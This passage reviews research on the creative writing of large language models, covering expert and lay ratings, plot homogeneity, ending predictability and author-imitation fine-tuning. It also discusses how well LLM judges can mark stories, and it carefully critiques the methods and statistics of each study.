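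The experts agreed moderately on individual questions, averaging 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement was highest for subtext and originality of theme (0.66) and, surprisingly, lowest for coherence and the balance of scene and summary (0.27). They agreed more on how many questions a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using the whole set of questions. Some of that agreement must come from the large gap between the professionals' stories and the models'. Experts might agree much less about twelve stories of similar quality.

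The three models also answered the fourteen questions themselves and agreed with the majority of experts about as often as expected by chance. Their average agreement ranged from −0.006 to 0.035.

The comparison was somewhat unequal. The researchers gave the models the professionals' plots so that the test wouldn't measure the ability to invent one. But the professionals had chosen those plots themselves, while the models worked from a one-sentence summary that could easily leave out whatever made the plot interesting. The models' stories were also expanded repeatedly, which probably hurt their pacing, and the magazine's editors had picked the professional stories from many others. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the test reflects a Western, "highbrow" taste. A well-told traditional myth could lose marks for its form and for keeping to one point of view.

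The scores are out of date because these models are more than three years old. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) still presents the gap as a finding about AI-generated literature in general. *Fabula* (2026) is more careful, dating the failure of LLM judges to late 2023 and noting that newer models seem to write better.

### Sixty people and sixty models

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared models with ordinary people instead. Sixty people in Britain and sixty different models wrote stories of up to five sentences. Each story contained one of four sets of three cue words. For "stamp", "letter" and "send", the instructions ruled out the obvious story about stamping a letter and sending it. After the researchers removed stories of the wrong length,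 431 remained.

Software scored the stories for diversity, novelty and surprise, using semantic distance, a number for how different two words or texts are in meaning. A story's semantic diversity is its average distance from all the other stories with the same cue words. The other two measures use *D*, the average distance between the main words in a text:

novelty = 2 × |*D* of the story − *D* of all the stories together|

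surprise = 2 × average change in *D* from one sentence to the next

People scored higher on all three measures, while the models wrote longer stories with more complicated sentences. The models' stories contained "in the heart of the" 33 times, whereas no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human stories.

The diversity measure is easy to defend, but the novelty and surprise measures only loosely match what people mean by those words. Because the novelty formula ignores whether a difference is positive or negative, a story whose words are unusually close in meaning can score as high as one whose words are unusually far apart. Moving from a sentence about stamps to one about submarines adds no surprise if the words within each sentence are equally far apart in meaning.

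The researchers also collected ratings of creativity on a five-point scale:

| Judges | People's stories | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three LLMs | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so "expert" means less here than it does for literary agents and professors.

The experts gave higher ratings to stories that were unlike the others. The non-experts and the LLMs preferred stories with many different words and gave lower ratings to the unusual ones. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that elaborate language looks creative to untrained readers. That may be right, but their analysis doesn't account for whether a person or a model wrote each story. The models' stories were wordy and similar to one another, so judges who liked them for any other reason would produce much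 the same pattern.

The experts didn't know whether a person or a model had written each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time, so their ratings may partly reflect a dislike of machine writing. The non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the models' stories.

### Who the models are up against

The models lost to professionals nearly every time, but won or lost against ordinary people depending on the judges. Ismayilzada and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the same five-sentence task, in which judgments by non-experts and GPT-4 showed no significant difference in creativity between ordinary people's stories and those of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

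Much of the difference comes from the standard of comparison. Smooth, elaborate prose can impress readers when compared with the work of an average person writing for an online study, but it is no advantage over Annie Ernaux, who can write smooth prose and also knows what to leave out. Story length probably matters too. Five sentences leave little room to develop a character or make an ending feel earned, so the things professionals do best barely count.

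Ordinary people are the better comparison for functional competence, because the question is whether a model can use language as competent speakers do. Nearly everyone is unable to write a story fit for *The New Yorker*, so a model's failure to do so doesn't set it apart from ordinary people. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateurs to their study but decided against it, partly because of the cost and partly because people recruited online might have used an LLM to write their stories.

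### Models trained to imitate particular authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, again compared models with expert writers, this time at imitating other authors. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American creative writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. For each passage, the writers received twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen, taken from a real passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

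The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to turn each description back into the author's own words. They left the test passage out of this training.

The 28 writers judged pairs of passages, one human and one by AI, without knowing which was which and never including their own. So did 516 general readers with college degrees. They chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task that also showed the author's original, the one closer to the author's style. The AI passage won this share of the choices:

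| Judges | Quality, instructions only | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, instructions only | Style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

(The figures for instructions only are calculated from the published odds ratios.)

The odds ratios themselves look more dramatic. If *p* is the chance that a judge chooses the AI passage, the researchers divide the odds of choosing AI by the odds of choosing the human:

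odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

The experts chose AI for quality 58% of the time, about 1.4 times as often as they chose the human, but this becomes a ratio of about 1.9. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives the experts' preference for AI as 62%. It appears to use the same expert judgements but count the majority verdict of three judges on each pair. If three independent judges each choose AI 58% of the time, the majority will choose AI about 62% of the time, so the 62% isn't a second confirmation.

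Expert judges clearly preferred the human writing before fine-tuning, but narrowly preferred the AI writing after it. The 58% figure has a margin of error from 52% to 63% and is based on only 30 AI passages, one per author. The change seems to be partly due to fewer clichés. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

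### Good imitation and new ideas

One pair of passages imitates the novelist Marilynne Robinson. Both include a longing for berries, a statue of a woman, Lot's wife and a crowd of lost children, presumably because both writers worked from the same description of Robinson's original. An expert preferred the AI version for its rhythm, quoting a sentence about an absence "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". The line is good, but the berries, the statue and the children came from the instructions, and the model had learned the voice from Robinson's books.

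The experiment is strong evidence that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author over a few hundred words, and fairly good evidence that people like the result. Creativity is usually defined as a combination of novelty and value. The judges were assessing value and hardly considered novelty, since nobody asked them which passage was more original. In an interview afterwards, one expert worried about having chosen what was easier to read over what was more unusual.

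Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the task still requires originality, because a writer has to find the words, sentence structure and narrative voice to turn a summary into literature. This is a fair point about style if the model isn't copying. They checked for copying and found little overlap with the original passages. The check was necessary because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuned models can reproduce long stretches of published books.

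The human writers were also at a disadvantage because they had to imitate someone else's voice, which the professionals of 2023 did not. The researchers acknowledge that people from writing programmes may not be especially good at this. They didn't compare the quality of the AI passages with that of the real authors' passages, because judges might have recognised the originals. So the result doesn't show that a model can write better than Robinson, and it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that professionals' own stories were much better than the models' stories.

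The researchers cite a quiz in *The New York Times* as further support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. But a blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), quotes the newspaper's explanation that the AI chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version, so a person had again supplied the starting point. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and statistics, adds that the quiz passages were too short to need sustained coherence.

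The same is true of a 450-word piece in the style of Robinson, which is too short for a plot. Whole stories are a harder test of novelty, because the writer has to decide what happens. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that these decisions distinguish AI stories from human ones even after editing has removed the differences in style.

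## Similar plots and predictable endings: two tests of 2026

Judges can disagree about how creative a story is because "creative" can mean so many things. In 2026 two groups of researchers asked narrower questions. One compared plots to find out whether models keep producing the same story, and the other measured how early in a story a program can predict the ending.

### Comparing plots three at a time

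In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used sets of three stories written for the same prompt. One story was the reference, and an annotator chose which of the other two had the more similar plot. Annotators compared theme, events and outcome, and ignored style, setting, names and length.

Suppose the prompt is "Someone hides a present and the wrong person finds it." In the reference story, Ada hides a cake for Jonas, a neighbour finds it and owns up, and they all share it. In story A, a sailor hides an engagement ring, and his captain finds it, returns it and marries the couple. In story B, Ada hides a cake for Jonas and a burglar eats it. Story A's plot is closer to the reference story, even though story B has the same names and cake, because in both the reference story and story A the finder is honest and everyone ends up happy.

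The researchers took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories for one another's prompts. For each prompt they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. The two had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. Each of ten models then wrote two stories per prompt. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, some smaller open models, and three versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from successive stages of its training.

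These stories make 53,240 sets of three, too many for people to read, so GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and another program turned the summaries into lists of numbers and measured which were more alike. As a check, one person in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 sets. They agreed with each other 86% of the time, and the automatic method agreed with them 82% of the time.

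When the reference was a human story and the candidates were another human story and a model's, the human candidate was closer only 30.8% of the time. The figure would be about 50% if human stories were as close to one another as to models' stories. When the reference was a model's story, a second story by the same model was closer than one from another source 80% to 90% of the time for most models, 73.9% for Kimi K2.5, and 62.6% for the earliest OLMo version, the lowest of any model. Different models' stories also resembled one another. When the reference was by a model, a human story was the closer of the two candidates only 9% to 17% of the time.

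A human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. If human plots were dots scattered over a map, the models' plots would cluster near the middle, which is nearer to most of the dots than another dot picked at random. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly suggest that leading models converge on a "mean" story.

The exact percentage for people depends on the models in the comparison. In a second analysis, GPT-5 judged the stories directly, and only its most confident verdicts counted. The human figure was then 6.8% in the group with the leading models but 50% in the group with the three OLMo versions, whose stories differed from a human story about as much as another person's would. The human check also provides little evidence on this point, because only 11 of its 100 sets compared a human story and a model's against a human reference. People chose the model's story in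 eight of those 11.

Comparing two stories by two people with two stories by one model also seems unfair, since a person who answers the same prompt twice might repeat herself. But that wouldn't explain why stories by different companies' models are so alike. The upvotes may matter more, because if Reddit users reward an unexpected take on a prompt, the human stories in the study are probably more varied than most amateur fiction.

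Thennal D K and Hatzel tried two common remedies. They raised the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. They tested this only on the OLMo versions, and it clearly helped only the earliest one. They also had the models take turns, showing each one all the earlier stories by its group and asking for a story as different as possible. The models repeated themselves somewhat less, but their stories were still much closer to one another than to people's stories.

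### Good stories in a repetitive set

A teacher might give top marks to a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper, then discover that half the class has written about one. The story is no worse, but the teacher now knows its idea wasn't very original. Experts who assess one story at a time, as in the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, can easily miss such repetition.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories with simple requests such as "Write a story." The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories and "keeper" in 48.1%, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. Overall, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which also included "Mara", "Elara" and "clockmaker". The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a large collection of recent novels.

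The requests were very vague, so a model had little reason to write about anything else. Names and settings are also easier to change than plots. Someone who asks for a story about a dentist in Lima won't get one about a lighthouse, but may still get the usual plot, which is what Thennal D K and Hatzel measured.

### Too many happy endings

An older study shows how plots can lack variety. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia's synopses of lesser-known films with synopses that GPT-4 wrote from each film's genre, a reworded title and the opening situation. Trained annotators sorted 440 synopses into seven story arcs, which describe how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

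The most common arc was "Man in a Hole", in which somebody is doing well, gets into trouble and gets out again. Ada's story would have this arc if she lost the key an hour before the party and found it just in time. This arc accounted for 30.7% of the human synopses and 51.3% of GPT-4's. The three arcs that end badly made up 28.8% of the human synopses but only 5.9% of GPT-4's. One of these, the steady decline called "Riches to Rags", accounted for 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's.

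GPT-4 also introduced the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did, and its synopses became less tense from about the middle onwards. Tian and colleagues tested only GPT-4 for this, which is now a very old model, and they used synopses rather than finished stories. But an early climax followed by a happy ending would make a story easy to predict, and researchers have since measured predictability directly.

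### Guessing the ending a hundred times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, call their measure 100-Endings. A language model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, reads a story up to a certain sentence and describes how it might end, 100 separate times. A smaller Qwen3 model compares each guess with the rest of the story and marks it right or wrong. The procedure is repeated after almost every sentence from 10% to 99% of the way through, with the score at each point calculated as follows:

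score at one point = number of wrong guesses / 100

The story's score is the average over all the points. Sui and colleagues take a high score as a sign of tension, because a reader who can't tell how a story will end has a reason to keep reading.

Here are two invented versions of a story in which Ada hides a cake and Jonas finds the key. In the first, he tells her at once, they both laugh and the party begins. In the second, he puts the key back without a word, and Ada spends the evening wondering whether he knows. To keep the sums short, there are only four points:

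| Share of the story read | Wrong guesses, first version | Wrong guesses, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 80 | 85 |
| 60% | 70 | 75 |
| 90% | 10 | 60 |
| Story's score | 0.625 | 0.775 |

The versions differ mainly near the end, where the scores are 0.10 and 0.60. Sui and colleagues therefore also report a late score, which averages only the points from the 80% mark of the story onward.

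They compared 261 stories from *The New Yorker* with two collections of amateur fiction and with stories by the ten models that then led EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a popular leaderboard. EQ-Bench has Claude Sonnet 4 mark stories out of 100 on 22 criteria, such as the quality of the prose. The results were:

| Stories | 100-Endings | Late score | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.61 |
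| Tell Me a Story (amateurs in workshops) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.89 |
| StoryStar (amateurs, unedited) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.81 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.329 | 83.80 |

After most of a *New Yorker* story, about 61 guesses in 100 are still wrong, compared with about 22 for the models' stories. On EQ-Bench, however, the models score higher than *The New Yorker*. Sui and colleagues conclude that EQ-Bench does not capture tension, the quality that models most lack.

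### How solid the two rankings are

The EQ-Bench result is weaker than it looks. Sui and colleagues had only 53 of the *New Yorker* stories scored, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the ten models' average lead could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's lead is harder to attribute to chance. But one criterion is how well a story follows instructions, which is a poor fit for magazine stories written without a prompt, and an LLM judge may prefer the way models write.

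EQ-Bench separates the human groups better than 100-Endings does. It scores the *New Yorker* stories well above the workshop stories, and the workshop stories well above the unedited ones. On 100-Endings, the two amateur groups are close together, and the unedited stories have the better late score. This suggests that unpredictable endings are not a good guide to quality.

Length explains part of the gap in late scores. The *New Yorker* stories average 3,365 words and the models' 1,367, so the last fifth of a magazine story has far more room for something unexpected. Among stories of roughly 1,800 to 3,100 words, the late scores are 0.551 for the magazine and 0.295 for the models. Among those of roughly 1,100 to 1,800 words, they are 0.325 and 0.222. *The New Yorker* still leads in every length group, but the gap is much smaller among the shorter stories than overall. Genre matters less,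 as the magazine's love stories scored 0.746 overall, compared with 0.564 for the models' romances.

### What else makes an ending hard to guess

A story can be unpredictable because it is incoherent rather than tense. Nobody could guess how the most garbled stories from the Göttingen experiment would end, for example. Sui and colleagues accept this and call unpredictability necessary for tension but not sufficient. The comparison of plots has a similar weakness, since two stories made of random events would have very little in common.

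Even "necessary" may be too strong. Audiences who know how *Oedipus Rex* ends can still find it tense, because they are waiting for Oedipus to find out. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", one of the *New Yorker* stories, scores only 0.403, far below the models' average. Its score rises and falls sharply from sentence to sentence, and Sui and colleagues count such reversals with a separate measure.

The choice of guesser is another problem. Qwen3 guesses the kind of ending a language model would write, and Thennal D K and Hatzel found that different models write similar plots. So Qwen3 may be good at predicting other models' stories because it would have written similar ones. A human reader might find those stories less predictable, or the magazine's stories more predictable. Using one model to write and another to guess, as Sui and colleagues did, doesn't solve this if both models would produce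 the same endings.

Their human check is inconclusive because it included only six stories, all by models. Five humanities experts rated how well each story kept up its tension. The ratings tended to rise with the 100-Endings score (a rank correlation of 0.657), but with six stories this could easily be chance (p = 0.156). The highest-scoring story (0.865) had an average rating of 2.6 out of 5, and the lowest-scoring story (0.449) had 2.4.

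Three of the experts also checked 600 of the guesses. When two of them agreed on whether a guess was right, the smaller Qwen3 model gave the same verdict 68.3% of the time. It was least reliable late in the story, where the experts agreed with each other most and the gap between the models and the magazine is widest. The instructions may partly explain this, since the model could accept a guess with "a matching emotional arc", while the experts had to reject any guess whose main event didn't happen.

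Sui and colleagues also assume that *New Yorker* fiction is better, and treat its top ranking as evidence for their measure. The assumption is reasonable for overall quality, and the experts in the 2023 comparison would have agreed. But the magazine's stories may be hard to predict partly because literary fiction favours open endings. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks an attractive guest home, and the story ends without an affair or a clear refusal. People who read romances usually want the couple to end up together, so it would be odd to mark a romance down for a predictable ending.

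Models seem to write more settled endings than people do. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) supports this finding, reporting that most human stories leave something about a character unresolved, while models more often bring their characters to a definite conclusion.

### Planning a less predictable story

Sui and colleagues then tried to make models' stories less predictable. A model read or recalled a well-known story and listed seven important moments in it and the technique used in each. It adapted the list to a new idea, noting what each scene should reveal or hold back and how the stakes should rise. Then it wrote a new story from this plan.

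Planning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score from 0.606 to 0.749, nearly the magazine's level. It also raised the late score from 0.137 to 0.340, closing a little under half of the gap to 0.607. GPT-5.2 closed about two-fifths of its late gap and Claude Opus 4.6 about a quarter. None of the three models' EQ-Bench scores changed reliably. The well-known story was unnecessary, because Sonnet did about as well when it made the plan from scratch.

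One prompt asked for a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. In the version Sonnet wrote without a plan, the owner invites him into the back room for tea about two-thirds of the way through. This makes their attraction obvious, and most guesses about the ending were right from that point on. In the version written with a plan, the two part without mentioning their attraction. The owner notices an error in her accounts: "She sat with the mistake for a moment before she fixed it."

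That ending is more interesting, but there is only weak evidence that planning adds tension for human readers. Sui and colleagues used the experts' verdicts on the sampled guesses to estimate how the six stories would have scored with human judges. The unplanned stories stayed at 0.67, while the planned ones fell from 0.69 to 0.58, which would make the planned stories more predictable. Six stories are too few to establish that either, and Sui and colleagues treat the result as a warning against firm conclusions.

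### Lack of ability or effect of training

*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese fiction, attributes the lack of variety to models' inability to understand what each part of a story is for. Some older evidence supports this explanation. Tian and colleagues found that the models of 2024 were worse than people at identifying a story's arc and turning points. When they asked GPT-4 for a particular arc, it succeeded only 54% of the time on average, and 33% for "Riches to Rags". But repetitive stories alone don't prove that models lack this understanding, because a writer who understands many plots may still keep using one.

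In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that training is largely responsible. They had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human stories at four stages of its training. After pretraining, the model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as that of *New Yorker* writers. After training on example answers, it varied 84% as much as theirs. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it varied about half as much as theirs. About 47% of the pretrained model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% of people's and 7.5% of the final model's. The final model wrote in almost the same style whether continuing a magazine story or an amateur's.

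So the pretrained model had variety, though much of it may have been useless. Thennal D K and Hatzel left the pretrained version of their smaller OLMo model out of their study because its stories weren't coherent. Later training seems to have removed a lot of nonsense and some worthwhile variety. Li and colleagues measured style, emotion and changes of topic, but didn't ask readers which continuations they preferred.

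Preference training is a plausible cause of the similarity, because people comparing two equally correct answers tend to choose the more conventional one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which variety persisted through training on examples and fell during preference training. That fits the relatively low self-similarity of the earliest OLMo version. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, most of the fall in stylistic variety came in the earlier stage, so preference training can't be the whole explanation.

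Hamilton and Mimno found that only about 4% of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of their 11 words. In the preference data the share was 8%, still far below 88%. A model can therefore pick up a strong habit from relatively few examples. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models towards the safest stories, since many of the others contain copyrighted characters or sexual content.

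Poems show the difference between what a model can do and what it usually does. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems by 16 models. Every model used thousands of different rhyming words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published poems. Rhymes are much simpler than plots, though, so this doesn't show that models could also write thousands of good plots that they seldom use.

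Further training can restore variety in some tasks. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's survey answers and computer programs. The variety of the models' output moved towards the human level, which meant a decrease for some that had started out too varied. Nobody has yet shown the same for story plots.

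Prompting gives mixed results. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), continuations of the same story usually differed considerably, even without special instructions. Asking for a story "as different as possible" had little effect in Thennal D K and Hatzel's experiment, but more specific instructions have worked better. When Tian and colleagues named an arc in each prompt, annotators found the resulting stories more varied in 68% of comparisons, even though GPT-4 often did not follow the arc. Plans that specified what information to withhold also made endings harder for Qwen3 to guess.

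Just as models kept better track of what a character knows after a reminder, they can often write a less familiar story when told what should be different about it. But a person answering a prompt on Reddit has to think of an unfamiliar plot without such help. Training may well be the main reason that models seldom do this, but as long as someone else has to supply the plot, it remains unclear how well they could invent one themselves.

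## Whether LLM judges can mark stories

The Göttingen student model was trained on Llama's marks, o4-mini found the contradictions in ConStory-Bench, and Claude Sonnet 4 produces the EQ-Bench ranking. All three depend on an LLM judge detecting what happens in a story. If a judge gives polished sentences high marks for coherence or creativity, a test meant to measure functional competence measures formal competence instead. The scores alone wouldn't reveal this, because stronger models tend to write both better sentences and better stories.

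### A thousand stories and six criteria

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of stories built to test how well software can replace human raters. For each of 96 prompts from Reddit, it has one story by a person and one by each of ten computer systems, 1,056 in total. Three online workers marked each story from one to five for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy (how well they understood the characters' emotions), surprise, engagement and complexity.

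The workers often disagreed. The reliability of the average of three marks, where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for complexity, 0.29 for coherence and 0.28 for surprise. One prompt describes an afterlife in which an exterminator must fight every animal he ever killed. A system's story for this prompt includes the words "hell was a young man, and he was lying on his floor". It got 5, 2 and 4 for coherence, and the human story got the same three marks.

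Marks for different criteria were also correlated, especially those for coherence and engagement (0.62). This may be because readers enjoy stories that make sense, or because of a halo effect, in which one general impression influences every mark. Of 72 automatic measures, a count of repeated three-word sequences best matched people's coherence marks for single stories. The match was weak (0.38), but it suggests that even human marks for coherence partly reflect the surface of the text.

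Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, then had four language models mark the HANNA stories. To compare these marks with people's, they used Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of stories:

correlation = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

The best judge, a 13-billion-parameter model called Beluga, had a correlation of 0.25 with human marks on single stories. Ignoring ties, it ranked about 62 in 100 pairs of stories in the same order as people did, compared with 50 for guessing. When the researchers averaged each system's marks before comparing them, the correlation rose to 0.70, or 85 in 100 pairs of systems. A single human rater reached 0.73, though this is slightly inflated because each rater's own marks were part of the human average.

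Averaging helps because a judge's errors on individual stories partly cancel out. But the systems also ranged from early story generators, which people gave very low marks, to GPT-2. A judge could probably rank many of them correctly from their sentences alone.

Beluga gave a story much the same mark each time, but a judge can repeat the same mistake. Giving it detailed guidelines for each mark slightly lowered its agreement with people.

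Beluga's explanations were less impressive than its rankings. Three people checked each of 100 explanations and found faulty grammar in 2% of them, but 31% contained claims that Beluga hadn't supported with evidence from the story. Beluga also left out the explanation for 40% of the marks it gave with the guidelines, although the instructions asked for one.

### The formal-quality hypothesis

Chhun and colleagues suggest that the LLM judges may have been marking vocabulary, syntax and grammar, regardless of the criterion they were given. Citing Mahowald and colleagues' distinction, they propose that giving a mark draws on formal competence, while explaining it takes functional competence. People may have a similar bias towards well-written text, which would help to explain why the judges' marks agreed with theirs.

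This is only a hypothesis, and HANNA can't settle it, because a system that writes broken sentences probably also writes incoherent stories. A better test would vary grammar and coherence separately. For example, a researcher could write four versions of the story about Ada's cake and ask a judge to mark only their coherence:

| Grammar | Where Ada finds the key | Expected mark from a judge of coherence | Expected mark from a judge of formal quality |
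|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | In the jar | High | High |
| Correct | In her coat | Lower | High |
| Broken | In the jar | High | Low |
| Broken | In her coat | Lower | Low |

de Langis and colleagues have in effect tested the first two rows, and most of their judges gave contradictory stories nearly the same marks as consistent ones. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) applied a similar method to other kinds of text. When the researchers damaged a text's coherence, GPT-3.5's marks fell by less than 0.2. These results fit the hypothesis, but a judge that simply gives everything a high mark would produce them too. The version with broken grammar and a consistent plot would tell the two explanations apart.

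Another approach is to remove differences in formal quality and see whether judges can still choose the better text. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) did this with 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, all by language models. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and tried to match the lengths of the texts in each pair. At least two of three trained annotators had to agree on which text was better in creativity, style and emotional effect.

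Fourteen LLM judges chose the same text as the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. One specialised model, trained to reason before it scores a text, reached 81.8% in English. The paper's summary gives this figure for such models as a group, but the three tested averaged about 65% across both languages.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on a sample of the same pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time without written criteria and 57% with them. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the annotators 58% or 59% of the time either way. The older Qwen3-32B did best, at up to 64%.

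When both texts are competently written, LLM judges predict trained readers' preferences poorly. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't show that the judges relied on grammar in earlier comparisons. Their preferences may simply differ from the readers'. The pairs also include advertisements and social media posts, and the annotators chose between texts on creativity, not coherence.

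One result contradicts the hypothesis. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, showed seven small models short stories, each paired with the same words in random order. When asked which text was better, every model chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two models with only pretraining still did well, but the five with further training failed. Four mostly picked whichever text came first, and the fifth chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, which a judge that always rewarded grammar would not do. Nik Khah and Bahreini think this fifth model took "creative" to mean "unusual".

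These models have only 7 billion parameters, and a leading model is unlikely to make the same mistake. But the experiment shows that the name of the criterion can matter a great deal, even if the judge doesn't understand it as people do.

### Two hundred stories and a generous judge

The most detailed recent comparison is by Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human stories from Reddit and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each for other prompts from the same forum. In an online survey, 115 people completed 441 evaluations, marking stories from one to five on eleven dimensions. The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, used the same definitions of these dimensions. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written a story.

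These are the average marks on five of the dimensions:

| Dimension | People on human stories | People on models' stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |

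People found the two groups about equally creative and reliably preferred the models' stories on only two dimensions, elaboration and, surprisingly, authenticity. The LLM judge preferred the models' stories on all eleven. It gave every model story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so those marks can't be used to tell a good model's stories from a weaker one's.

Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to compare the judge's marks with people's marks on the human-written stories, where the judge's marks varied more. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's marks for surprise were almost unrelated to people's.

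Automatic measures did no better. Perplexity had a weak negative correlation with nearly all the human marks, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text consists of word sequences already on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's marks for creativity. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and marks for elaboration.

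Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference for models' stories a self-preference, but the judge was Llama, and Llama wrote none of the stories. The judge might instead favour text that it can easily predict. It did give lower marks for originality and novelty to stories whose words it predicted less well. But that might be because the human stories were less predictable and got lower marks for some other reason, such as spelling mistakes.

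The results give some evidence of a bias towards the surface of a text, though not specifically towards grammar. The judge's marks for creativity were most closely related to its marks for elaboration, whereas people's were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. To test the role of grammar, one could correct only the language of the human stories and see whether the judge's marks for novelty rise.

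The human marks have weaknesses too. Each story had only about 2.2 evaluations, so one reader's taste could change its average considerably, and no judge could match such averages closely. 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into that language. Gemini may have smoothed out some clumsy sentences, which would make the human stories look more like the models'.

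Newer judges can also prefer machine writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared sections of good academic papers with versions written by these two models. They chose the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote it and which one judged. Fiction might give a different result, but these judges are much stronger than Llama 3.3.

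### When judges agree with people

LLM judges do much better when the question is narrow. In the comparison of plots by Thennal D K and Hatzel, the automatic method agreed with people on which stories were alike almost as often as the people agreed with each other. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and an LLM judge checked 100 texts for features such as genre, tone, completeness and whether they followed the prompt. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

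In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, three people and several LLM judges assessed 200 short retellings. They marked whether each was logical, whether its events were connected and whether it was complete. Each retelling also got a score for the number of plot stages it contained. Gemini 3 Flash's marks had an average correlation of 0.44 with the people's marks, compared with 0.40 between a typical person's marks and those of the other two. Gemini had a small advantage because its marks were compared with the median of three people, which is steadier than the median of two.

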